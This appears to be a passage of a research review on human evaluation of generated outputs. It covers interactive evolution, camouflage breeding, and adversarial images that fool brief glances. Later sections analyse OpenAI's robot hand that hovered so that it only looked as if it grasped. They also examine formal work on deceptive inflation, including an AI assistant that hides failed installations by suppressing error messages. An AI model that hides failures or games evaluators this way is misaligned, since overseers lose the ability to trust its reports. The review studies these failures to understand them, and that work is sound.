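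The creativity search clearly outperformed the distance search on creativity and novelty. Its advantage over random pictures was less certain, with p-values of 0.08 for creativity and 0.41 for novelty. None of the differences in appeal was statistically significant. People may therefore find a set of pictures more creative without liking it more.

### Paying strangers to judge

In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen avoided tiring any one person by paying many people for judgments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each task paid five cents for rating nine images for aesthetic appeal on a scale from 1 to 5. Five people rated each set of images, and a run lasted ten generations, so the ratings for a run cost $2.50. A total of 726 people completed 2,300 evaluations. Of the 620 who worked on the main image experiments,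 419 did only one task and never saw what their ratings had led to.

The researchers first tried breeding from the images with the highest average ratings. This favoured mediocre images that nobody disliked over interesting ones that divided people. They then gave each image offspring in proportion to the number of people who ranked it top. This protects images that a minority loves, but a minority may also rank an image top just because it is striking, and the two cases look the same in the ratings.

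Lehman and Miikkulainen also collected ten separate evaluations of the winners from different generations. When the runs started from images that a program had already selected for complexity and rarity, the final winners scored significantly higher than the starting ones. So people who hadn't done the breeding also saw the improvement. This result doesn't rule out a bias shared by the breeders and the evaluators, because both groups came from the same marketplace and answered the same question.

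In another experiment, people rated arrangements of the same four pictures, which began bunched in a corner and spread out over ten generations. Separate evaluators again found the final winners significantly more attractive than the first. Human selection can evidently improve a design even when there is little room for novelty.

### Music that moved towards the familiar

MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, bred short loops of sound in the DarwinTunes project. Almost 7,000 people rated the loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", according to New Music USA's *DarwinTunes and Cultural Reductionism*. The best-liked loops produced offspring that combined their parents' genes with random mutations, and the rest died out. The population evolved for 2,513 generations. The Living Image Project, which also pooled the votes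 of many strangers, ran for only 25 generations.

Because people rate candidates relative to the others on offer, MacCallum and colleagues also asked listeners to rate loops from across the whole run. These independent ratings rose significantly early on but soon levelled off, according to a summary of a commentary by Chris Adami from the BEACON Center, an American evolution research centre. Rhythmic complexity and clear chords both made loops more appealing, and they tended to occur together. Mixing two parents' genes was probably breaking up good combinations of these traits. On this account, the plateau came from the way the program made offspring, so it isn't evidence that listeners had grown tired or careless.

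The loops also came closer to the harmonies and rhythms of Western pop. The review *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* takes this as a sign that listeners chose on aesthetic grounds and not at random. If listeners had mainly rewarded novelty, the music would probably have moved away from familiar styles. But the early loops were hardly music, so a conventional chord may have been novel for a while.

Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, object that DarwinTunes exaggerates the role of selection in real musical culture. People reshape tunes as they learn them and pass them on, rather than copying them with rare, random errors. In experiments where people learned an artificial language from one another, the language acquired basic properties of real languages even though nobody selected the better versions. This is a good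 reason not to treat DarwinTunes as a model of music history, but it is less of a problem for the claim that ratings shaped the loops, because the changes between generations of loops were random.

### Telling novelty bias from random copying

A new song, name or picture can spread because people prefer new things, but it can also spread by luck. Research on cultural evolution offers a way to tell the two apart. The starting point is random copying, in which people copy what is around them without preferring any variant, and occasionally invent a new one. O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017), in *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, add a bias by changing how strongly variants compete. Under random copying, every variant holds back every other with the same strength, α. With a bias towards novelty of strength ε, between 0 and 1, the strengths become

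effect of a newer variant on an older one = α(1 + ε)

effect of an older variant on a newer one = α(1 − ε).

At ε = 0 this is random copying again. At ε = 1, older variants don't hold back newer ones at all. Novelty here means recent arrival, but in a panel of pictures it often means being unlike the others shown.

Counting how many times each variant appears over a long period can help show whether people copy at random or with a bias for or against novelty. If copying is random and inventions are rare, about half of all variants appear once and are never copied, about an eighth appear twice and a sixteenth three times. At higher counts, the share of variants that appear k times is roughly proportional to k^(−3/2), so variants with ten times as many appearances are about 32 times rarer. At very high counts, the share falls even faster. A bias towards novelty produces fewer variants that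 nobody copies, more with moderate success and fewer very big hits, because newer rivals soon displace each success. A bias against novelty has the opposite effect.

O'Dwyer and Kandler applied this test to every baby name registered in South Australia from 1944 to 2013. More names appeared only once, and more were extremely common, than random copying predicts. A bias against new names that fades once a name catches on fitted the data much better. The researchers don't claim this proves that parents think this way, because some other process might produce the same pattern. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (2021), which followed the rise and fall of names in the United States, also rejects random copying.

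The test is sensitive to missing data. When O'Dwyer and Kandler left out names with fewer than five registrations in a given year, as many public records do, the same data seemed to show a bias towards novelty. Picbreeder's published collection lacks the abandoned pictures, so it could likewise mislead anyone looking for novelty bias.

None of the breeding experiments above applied this test to its users' choices. They did find that instructions change what people select by gaze, that people breed towards symmetry when asked what they like, and that users seldom pick a picture that a program has chosen for being different. Makin and colleagues also looked for boredom, but people who had filled their screens with symmetrical patterns didn't turn back to irregular ones, at least within 20 generations. It remains plausible that people choose a picture because it differs from its neighbours,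 given the evidence that unusual items attract attention. A direct test would show the same picture among near-copies and among varied pictures, and compare how often people chose it.

### When novelty helps

A taste for the unusual can add useful variety to a search, but it leads to mistakes when the evaluator has a definite goal and picks something strange that doesn't help reach it. A program can instead supply the unusual candidates for a person to judge. Woolley and Stanley tried this in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, where a user bred a controller to drive a simulated robot through a maze. The maze had dead ends close to the goal, where a program that rewards closeness tends to get stuck. The user saw the paths of twelve robots, selected the promising ones and pressed one of three buttons. "Step" bred an ordinary new generation,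 "Optimize" searched for robots that finished closer to the goal, and "Novelty" searched for robots that ended up somewhere new.

The program measures a robot's novelty as the average distance from where it stopped to the 15 nearest stopping places of other robots, including those in an archive of earlier finds. A robot that stops in a part of the maze where few others have stopped scores highly, even if that part is a dead end.

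Six people with experience of evolutionary algorithms solved each of two mazes five times. The table gives the average number of robots each method had to test.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Person with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Reward for closeness to the goal | 55,066 | Solved in only 4 of 30 runs |

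Users made about 30 selections per solution, and the process took five to seven minutes on average, less than any of the automated methods needed. They pressed "Novelty" more than either of the other buttons, 48% of the time in the medium maze and 59% in the hard one. This doesn't show a novelty bias, because the button gave them useful alternatives to choose from. The records of where the robots stopped suggest that users rejected novel behavior that led nowhere. Far fewer robots stopped in dead ends than under novelty search alone, and clusters of them stopped at important corners.

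The people could see the whole maze, which gave them an obvious advantage. Woolley and Stanley included the reward for following the correct route partly to answer this objection, and people still needed far fewer tests. But the reward doesn't account for everything a person can see, such as a robot making needless loops. People may be less perceptive in tasks that are harder to picture.

The benefit of carefully chosen variety was less clear when people designed cars. *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?* (Walton, Evans and colleagues, 2024) reports on 808 sessions in which members of the public designed simple cars to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds, and on a laboratory study of 12 people. The program suggested either random earlier designs or the best design from each of several categories, such as cars with small or large wheels. The researchers found no convincing evidence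 that the selected designs helped people more than the random ones, although a mixture of both seemed useful.

Both tasks had a result that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. For the car, it was the distance travelled, and a maze run counted as solved only if the robot stopped within five units of the goal. A user who was drawn to an unusual but useless path lost some time but could not mistake it for a solution.

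## Camouflage bred by human hunters, and images that fool a brief glance

In the breeding experiments described so far, a picture usually benefited from catching the eye. Craig Reynolds, a researcher in computer graphics and artificial life, designed a game with the opposite rule, in which the player hunts for patterns on a photograph and removes the ones that stand out. The game first appeared in a 2010 poster, *Using interactive evolution to discover camouflage patterns*.

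In the full version of the game in Reynolds's *Interactive Evolution of Camouflage* (2011), the computer lays ten generated textures over a background photograph. The player "eats" the five most conspicuous by clicking on them, and the computer breeds five replacements from the survivors. Each texture is a small program made of nested instructions, such as spots of one colour on another. To make a child, the computer replaces a piece of one parent's instructions with a piece of the other's, then mutates the result. Stripes might, for example, replace one of the two colours in a spotted texture.

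*Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023) puts the length of a game at about 2,000 steps, or 10,000 clicks. Each step replaces only part of the population, so these steps are not directly comparable to the 10 or 20 generations that Takagi gives as the usual limit of human patience. In a remake of the game, *evo_camo_game* (2021), the player sees three textures at a time and removes one. The default population is 120, and a full run takes 2,000 to 3,000 steps, enough to replace the whole population 17 to 25 times.

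Most evolutionary programs promote their best candidates. Reynolds's program only removes the worst and treats the rest as equally good, which preserves variety. This approach also suits the task, since players could hardly pick out the texture that is hardest to see.

### How well the patterns hide

In *CamoEvo*, Hancock and Troscianko (2022) measured how much harder camouflage patterns become to find when bred against human searchers. They bred populations of 24 triangles on photographs of scrubland, leaf litter and spring vegetation. Volunteers from the University of Exeter saw one triangle at a time in a random place and had 15 seconds to click on it. The program bred from the triangles that took longest to find. Fifteen generations required 360 searches, which one person could finish within an hour.

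Search times rose significantly on all three backgrounds, though more slowly on vegetation. The triangles' average brightness and colour moved closer to those of their surroundings, and their markings became better at breaking up their outlines. Tired players would also have taken longer, but tiredness can't explain these changes in the triangles.

The program used the players' search times to determine how well each triangle was hidden, so the players didn't have to judge this themselves. A triangle that takes eight seconds to find loses under a 15-second limit but would survive a five-second limit. The time limit therefore affects what survives as well as how many mistakes people make.

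Cheney and colleagues used people's gaze to breed shapes, so shapes that drew attention had more offspring. In the camouflage game, a texture that draws attention is removed. CamoEvo can breed patterns for either camouflage or conspicuousness. Whether salience helps or harms a candidate therefore depends on the evaluator's task.

Reynolds wanted textures that people would overlook, so the game served its purpose. The same procedure is a problem when an evaluator is supposed to remove faulty outputs, because those with hidden faults survive along with the sound ones. The game shows that people's choices alone can make something progressively harder to see, but not how often a system would hide faults that it could avoid instead.

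The outcome also depends on whether the hunters improve. In the 2023 version, Reynolds replaced the player with a population of neural networks that learn as they hunt. They start out able to spot conspicuous objects in general, then specialize in finding the prey on a particular background. An evaluator who learns where to look for faults might likewise catch some that a newcomer would miss.

### Sixty-three milliseconds

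An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine learning model makes a mistake. A change that people barely notice can lead an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, to label a panda as a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such changes also mislead people who see the picture for only an instant.

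They used photographs of cats, dogs, spiders, snakes, broccoli and cabbages. To push a cat X towards "dog", their program searched for an altered picture X′ that minimised

−log P(dog | X′),

where P is the probability that the classifiers gave to "dog". No colour value could change by more than 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. This is enough for people to notice the change but usually not enough to alter what they see the picture as. The researchers built each alteration to work on ten classifiers at once, because a change that misleads many models is more likely to mislead another. They also blurred the classifiers' input to imitate the human eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of its gaze.

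Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten random black-and-white patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. People then had over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Some pictures were unaltered, and others carried a change designed to push the classifiers towards the wrong answer. For a third set, the researchers turned the change upside down before adding it. The flipped change was just as large but no longer matched the picture, and it hardly affected the classifiers.

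The table shows how many people were less accurate on the altered pictures than on each of the other two kinds. Some people did more than one task.

| Task | People | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than on pictures with the flipped change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the direction of the change made no difference, about half the people would appear in the last column. Two thirds do (61 of 91). *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, estimates the average increase in errors over the flipped version at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

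A lower score could still mean that the alteration had hidden useful detail, so Elsayed and colleagues added trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might show an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. In all three tasks, people chose the answer the image had been altered towards more than half the time, so the alteration influenced which mistake they made. This bias was significant only among the faster answers.

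Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time were generally not fooled, but they offer little evidence for this. They invite readers to look at the printed examples and give figures for one image of a spider, which hurried viewers often mistook for a snake. The figure for longer viewing comes from an email survey of 13 participants.

### Without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task online with 50 people, who could look for as long as they liked. The participants still misjudged more of the altered pictures (13.5%) than of the controls (8.9%). The researchers acknowledge that the alterations may have hidden some of the animals' features, which a longer look would not restore.

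The researchers then made much smaller changes and asked a different question. In one experiment, 389 people saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph, which stayed on the screen until they answered. The researchers had altered one version towards one category, such as "cat", and the other towards another, such as "truck", though the photograph showed neither. People had to say which version looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Their answers changed with the question, so they weren't simply picking the version that looked cleaner or more striking.

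The effect was reliable but small. With changes of at most 2 levels out of 255, people chose the version that the classifiers favoured 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. People also made few errors when naming what a single altered picture showed, even with changes of up to 16 levels, so the alterations mattered mainly when people had no better basis for choosing.

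Evaluators who compare two similar outputs may be in a similar position, although Christiano and colleagues let theirs call two clips equal. If evaluators must choose, a 52% preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.08 under the Bradley–Terry rule (the natural logarithm of 52/48). Collecting more choices would not remove this difference, because evaluators share the preference.

A system trained on ratings would have trouble finding such changes. The researchers' program could use the classifiers to calculate how to adjust every point of a picture. A person's choice gives only the winner, and it takes about 2,500 comparisons of the same pair before a 52% preference is two standard errors from chance. In the camouflage game, a single click can reveal that a bright texture stands out. The image experiments show that people share some weaknesses with classifiers, but nobody bred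 the pictures from human ratings, so they are not evidence that such training would find those weaknesses.

### How far people and classifiers agree

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, doubt that people and classifiers respond to adversarial images in much the same way. They found that agreement between the two was weak and varied greatly across people and images. It fell almost to chance once they controlled for which images and answers the experimenters had chosen. Much of the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Such guessing is less likely to explain the results from the image pairs in the 2023 study, since both versions came from the same photograph and differed very little.

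Other classifiers can produce far larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks trained to resist adversarial changes. Changes that mislead such networks are usually more meaningful to people too. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. At the largest change tested in the main experiments, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers altered pictures to resemble a particular new animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

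Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. Even 800 milliseconds is shorter than the three to five seconds evaluators spent on each comparison in early RLHF, so the result is weak evidence about careful inspection. It is also unclear whether these viewers were wrong. If a picture of a dog now has the features of a bird, "bird" may be a fair description. Elsayed and colleagues had anticipated this problem, noting that fooling people without a time limit will require a better source of ground truth than people's own labels.

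Later studies seem to have extended the 2018 experiment rather than repeated it. For example, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses pictures near the borders between a network's categories to bring out differences between people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested how well networks trained to resist adversarial changes predict human judgments. They generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two such networks give different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between those answers with no time limit.

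On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, a network's answers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. The majority choice of the other participants matched people's choices at least 85% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, and 17 other networks that weren't used to make the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time. But even when a network can generate changes that sway people, it may poorly predict what they will see in other pictures. Designers can't safely use one to predict which faults their evaluators will miss.

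### More time with ordinary pictures

People also make more errors about unaltered pictures when they see them only briefly. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 100 people answer two-choice questions online about 960 pictures from tests of AI vision. The researchers varied how long each picture was visible and whether people read the question before seeing it.

| Viewing time | Question only after the picture | Question also before the picture |
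|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% correct | 68.7% correct |
| As long as the person liked | 75.8% correct | 81.0% correct |

More time to look helped people more than knowing the question, and each helped more when people also had the other. People who know what to look for still need time to find it. Even in the best condition, people got 19% of the answers wrong. Some pictures contained details too small to make out on the screen, so more time would not have helped without a way to zoom in. On one set of questions about small details, accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 60.6%, and chance was 50%.

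Results for AI-generated pictures bear more closely on the problem of outputs that hide their faults. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, asked visitors to a website whether pictures were real photographs or made by AI. The researchers had generated over 3,000 pictures and kept 450 that did not look artificial at first glance. As in the camouflage game, people selected images that escaped notice, without a classifier to guide them. Many of the chosen pictures still had faults such as misshapen hands or shadows pointing in different directions.

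The website randomly varied the viewing time from one second to unlimited, and the researchers report that this significantly affected people's accuracy. Overall, people recognised the AI-generated pictures 76% of the time. The analysis left out pictures that more than 90% of people had judged correctly, so the remaining ones were harder to judge than the full set. People mistook the most convincing fake for a photograph 68% of the time.

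## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

People selected Kamali and colleagues' most convincing fakes, but the image generators did not learn from those choices. In June 2017, OpenAI described a case in which training on human choices itself caused a hidden fault. Its researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand learned to stop between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be holding the object.

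### What OpenAI reported

The robot hand example comes from a short passage and an animation in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the post that also introduced the backflip. The researchers warned that their method could produce "policies that trick the evaluators" and gave the hand as an example. They added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, and wrote that this addressed the problem.

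The researchers gave no success rate before or after the change, and a single animation illustrates both the trick and the white lines. They also didn't state how many people judged the hand, how many comparisons these people made, how long they looked or how often training ended in hovering. The passage is good evidence that the failure occurred, since the researchers were reporting a flaw in their own method, but we can't learn from it how common such failures are or how well the lines worked.

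Several later accounts cite the wrong source. Krakovna and colleagues and the survey *AI Deception* (2023) both credit the research paper by Christiano, Leike and others that accompanied the post, but that paper doesn't describe a grasping task in its main text or appendices. Its eight simulated robotics tasks involve running, swimming, balancing and reaching. The closest is Reacher, in which a robot arm must move a green dot near a red one.

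*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the joint work, doesn't mention the hand either. Its example of a system gaming its reward is the endless Pong rally, which had a different cause. In Pong, the reward model overestimated the reward in situations that nobody had judged, and more judgments would have corrected the error. With the hand, people saw the hovering and judged it to be a grasp, so more judgments from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake.

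Retellings have also added details. Most call the object a ball, which comes from the animation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) credits the right source and adds that supervisors mistakenly gave the policy high reward, which follows from OpenAI's account. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) says that the evaluators watched from a fixed viewpoint and that pretending was easier to learn than grasping. The viewpoint was probably fixed, because a second angle would have exposed the gap. The claim about learning is also plausible, but OpenAI published no training curves that would confirm it. *AI Deception* adds that the hand never touched the ball, but OpenAI wrote only that the hand appeared to be grasping it.

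### How people judged the other robots

In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, the clips lasted 1.5 seconds and contractors did most of the judging. At three to five seconds per comparison, the 700 comparisons for a typical task take between 35 minutes and an hour.

The researchers kept clips short because the reward model learned less per frame from longer clips, though it learned more per clip. But people needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, so the researchers tried to pick the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. This saves the evaluators' time but limits what they can see. A clip that continued until the hand lifted the ball, for example, would show whether the hand had a grip.

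These conditions may not have applied to the hand. Even within the paper, contractors judged most of the standard tasks, while the researchers judged two of the robots and all the new behaviours, including the backflip. OpenAI didn't report whether the people who mistook hovering for grasping were contractors or team members.

The contractors' instructions show that the researchers had considered what evaluators could not see. They told contractors to judge only events "you actually witness in the clip" and to click "can't tell" if a clip was hard to evaluate, in which case the program left the comparison out of the training data. In one task, a pendulum could move off the side of the screen. Contractors were told to prefer a clip with a visible, upright pendulum to one in which they could not see it, so the system was not rewarded for letting the pendulum leave the screen.

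Such rules work for gaps that the evaluator notices. Someone who sees fingers close in front of a ball has no reason to click "can't tell", because they believe they saw a grasp.

Torque, the turning force at a robot's joints, is another quantity that people can't see in a video. The standard versions of these robotics tasks penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty to make the comparison with human feedback fair. That was reasonable, but the same approach wouldn't work for grasping, because contact with the object is essential to the task.

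### Hovering without intent

Rewarding apparent success can produce hovering even if nothing in the system represents a camera, an evaluator or a lie. OpenAI published no history of the training, so the following sequence is only a plausible reconstruction.

At first the hand moves more or less at random. In some clips it ends up in front of the ball, and evaluators prefer these to clips in which it is nowhere near. That preference may be reasonable if they see these clips as progress. The reward model learns to predict a higher reward when the hand is in that region, and the reinforcement learning algorithm makes the movements that lead there more frequent. Evaluators then see more clips with the hand in front of the ball and pick the ones that look most like a grasp. Some of these may be real grasps, but random variation will produce apparent ones more often, because a real grasp requires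 the fingers to close on the ball at the right depth, while the hand can appear to grasp it at many depths.

A reward model with better information than the evaluator would not have prevented this. In the paper's robotics tasks, the reward model received the robot's own observations and actions, while people saw only a video. If the hand's reward model had a similar input, it may have had enough information to distinguish hovering from grasping. But it was trained to predict which clips people would choose, and people chose clips of the hand hovering.

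*AI Deception* makes the same point about intent. It counts the case as deception but attributes it to the structure of the training, and notes that the system was not explicitly aware of the evaluator. Other descriptions are more suggestive of intent. Krakovna and colleagues write that the system "learned to fool the human evaluator", and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists "bypassing human oversight on physical manipulation tasks" among its 26 anecdotes. These phrases describe the result fairly well, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the system planned it.

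The failure is mainly one of concealment. The hovering hand won because it looked like a grasping one, not because it drew more attention or persuaded anyone with an argument. The remedy fits this explanation, since the white lines gave evaluators information about depth that they had lacked. Hurried viewing may have contributed, as people can sometimes work out depth from shadows or movement if they look carefully. In that respect the hand resembles the pictures that people saw for a fraction of a second. But looking for longer doesn't help if the camera's view contains no clue to depth.

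### What training learns from a partial view

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse mathematically what happens when evaluators see only part of what a system did. They cite the robot hand as an earlier example.

Let s be everything that happens in one attempt, and let o(s) be the part of it that the evaluator sees. The true return G(s) is the total reward the evaluator would give if they knew everything. Since they see only o(s), they have to consider what might have produced it. Lang and colleagues describe this with a belief B(s′ | o), the probability the evaluator gives to the possibility that s′ happened, having seen o. The value the evaluator expects is the apparent return,

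G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′),

where the sum runs over all the possibilities s′. Two attempts that look the same to the evaluator always have the same apparent return, however different their true returns are.

The evaluator then compares attempts using the Bradley–Terry rule, but with apparent returns in place of true ones. Standard RLHF doesn't correct for this. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model would recover the apparent return, G_obs, exactly, apart from a constant that makes no difference. The policy is then trained to maximize the average apparent return, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs, although the designer wanted to maximize the average true return, J. The same applies to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

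The analysis idealizes the evaluator in some respects. It assumes a single person with fixed values who weighs the possibilities and averages them, making random errors that become rarer as the difference in value grows. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. They also note that nobody holds beliefs about every detail of a complex situation. People are more likely to form expectations about a few features they care about, such as whether the robot is holding the ball.

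### The hand in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for the hand. A real grasp is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Real attempts to grasp succeed half the time, and the evaluator can see when they fail. Hovering never succeeds but always looks like a grasp. The evaluator gives any apparent grasp an 80% chance of being real, so its apparent return is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

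Honest attempts appear to grasp half the time and visibly fail the other half, so their average apparent score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Hovering scores 0.8 every time. If depth cues such as the white lines let the evaluator recognise hovering, they also remove the doubt about real grasps.

| Behaviour | True score | Apparent score | Apparent score with depth cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
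| Hovering | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Without the cues, training favours hovering over real attempts to grasp by a factor of two, although hovering is worthless. Adding the cues makes the apparent scores equal the true ones, so training favours real attempts.

A more suspicious evaluator would not solve the problem, because an evaluator who can't tell real grasps from fake ones would discount both equally. If the evaluator gave apparent grasps only a 10% chance of being real, hovering would score 0.1 and honest attempts 0.05. In this example, hovering scores higher at any level of trust above zero. Lower trust narrows the gap in scores, which makes the evaluator's choices less consistent and provides a weaker training signal.

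Even if hovering looks like a grasp only some of the time and like a failure otherwise, it scores higher than real attempts as long as it looks like a grasp more often than they succeed. The incentive to hover is therefore strongest when grasping is hard, and it disappears if the robot can learn to grasp every time.

The 80% figure is correct if one attempt in nine is a hover, since the other eight are genuine attempts that produce four real grasps on average, and the hover adds one fake. As training makes hovering more common, 80% becomes far too high. An evaluator might eventually notice that something was wrong. Lang and colleagues show that the apparent and true averages would coincide for an ideal reasoner who always knew exactly what the current policy does, but they call this case unrealistic. Even such an evaluator would have trouble comparing two clips from the same policy, because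 an apparent grasp with a small chance of being real still looks better than an obvious miss.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues separate two kinds of mistake. The overestimation error of an attempt is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or 0 if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or 0 if it doesn't. In symbols,

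E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

Averaging these over everything a policy does gives the policy's errors. In the example without depth cues, hovering has an average overestimation error of 0.8 and no underestimation error. Honest attempts have no overestimation error but an average underestimation error of 0.1, because half of them are real grasps and the evaluator gives each of those 0.8 instead of 1.

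A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average apparent return. It looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more. Hovering fits this description when compared with honest attempts. Lang and colleagues call the inflation deceptive because they follow a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. That definition doesn't require intent, though they note that other researchers have added that condition.

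A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. It corrects the evaluator's doubts but gives up too much return to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with their adviser. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If they spend the whole hour going through the work in detail, the adviser is better informed but there is no time left to plan.

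The robot hand could do something similar. Suppose it can't hover, but can turn each ball it grasps towards the camera to show that the grasp is real, and that this sometimes makes it drop the ball, lowering its success rate from 50% to 45%. The evaluator is now certain about every grasp, so the apparent score is 0.45, compared with 0.4 for plain attempts. Training will favour the display, although it makes the robot worse at its task.

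The formal definitions don't always match the ordinary meaning of the words. Hovering also counts as overjustification, although it justifies nothing, because it has no underestimation error and a lower true return than honest attempts. A policy can have a large overestimation error and still be the best one available, so the errors describe a failure only in comparison with a better policy.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem states that these are the only two ways the training can go wrong. Compared with a policy that is truly the best but doesn't look it, a policy that looks the best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, so it doesn't cover a camera with random noise.

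The proof is little more than subtraction. Apparent return minus true return equals overestimation error minus underestimation error. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so the difference between its two returns must be larger. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Because it rests on this arithmetic, the theorem gives little information about how likely or harmful the failure is, but it does show what to look for when a policy looks better than it is.

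*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in terms of evaluation error, which is a policy's apparent average return minus its true average return. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true returns. In the example, the evaluation error is 0.8 for hovering and −0.1 for honest attempts. The difference is 0.9, which is more than the true loss of 0.5. The paper applies the idea to language models that carry out tasks with software tools, where the evaluator usually sees the final result but not the steps that led to it.

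### When a silent log looks suspicious

In Lang and colleagues' example, an AI assistant installs software, and the evaluator reads the log afterwards. The assistant first installs the drivers for a graphics card. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the card, either openly or with a command that suppresses error messages. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the drivers or hid a failed installation.

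The true values are 11 for installing both, 1 for stopping after the drivers and −4 for an open failure. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is an extra penalty for hiding it. Let p be the chance the evaluator gives, on seeing a log without any mention of CUDA, that the assistant has hidden a failure. An open failure is 5 points worse than stopping. Silence is worse by p × (5 + r) on average in the evaluator's eyes. The assistant therefore gains by hiding failures if

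p < 5 / (5 + r).

If r is 5, so that hiding a failure doubles its penalty, hiding failures is advantageous as long as the evaluator's suspicion stays below 50%. If there is no extra penalty, hiding them is advantageous unless the evaluator is certain that silence means failure.

Suspicion has more effect here than it did on the hand, because an open installation leaves a log that the evaluator can recognise. But too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, overjustification. When the CUDA installation will probably fail, the best course is to stop after the drivers. A suspicious evaluator will mistake the resulting silence for a hidden failure and mark it down. Training then favours an assistant that openly tries the installation even though it expects to fail, because the evaluator rates an open failure above silence.

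In a second, similar example, an assistant can install a Python package quietly, which the user prefers, or print a detailed log to prove that it did so. If the evaluator doubts that a quiet installation succeeded, training favours the detailed log.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated evaluators who followed the assumed rule. In the first, the learned behaviour changed from hiding failures to installing openly at exactly the point the formula predicts. In the second, it matched the prediction in all but four cases. These results confirm the mathematics for very small problems. They don't show how suspicious real evaluators are or whether people weigh possibilities as the rule assumes.

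### When feedback leaves the goal open

Training might work better if the designer knew what evaluators could see and what they believed about what they couldn't see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes this approach. But even knowing those beliefs completely may not be enough to work out what the evaluators want.

The hand shows why. Suppose the designer knows that the evaluator gives apparent grasps an 80% chance of being real, but doesn't know how much the evaluator values a grasp (g) or a hover (h), compared with 0 for a visible failure. The evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of an apparent grasp:

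0.8g + 0.2h = 0.8.

The true values, g = 1 and h = 0, satisfy this equation. So do g = 0.75 and h = 1, which describe a person who would rather have the robot hover. Both people would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so the designer could not work out from any number of comparisons which one is the evaluator. A system trained for the second set of values would hover all the time. Depth cues solve this problem too, because they let the evaluator judge grasps and hovers separately.

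Lang and colleagues give a general rule for what the feedback leaves unknown. A different set of values for the possible attempts fits the feedback as well as the true return does if, for everything the evaluator might see, the differences from the true return average to zero under the evaluator's belief. In the example, lowering g by 0.25 and raising h by 1 changes the average by −0.2 + 0.2 = 0.

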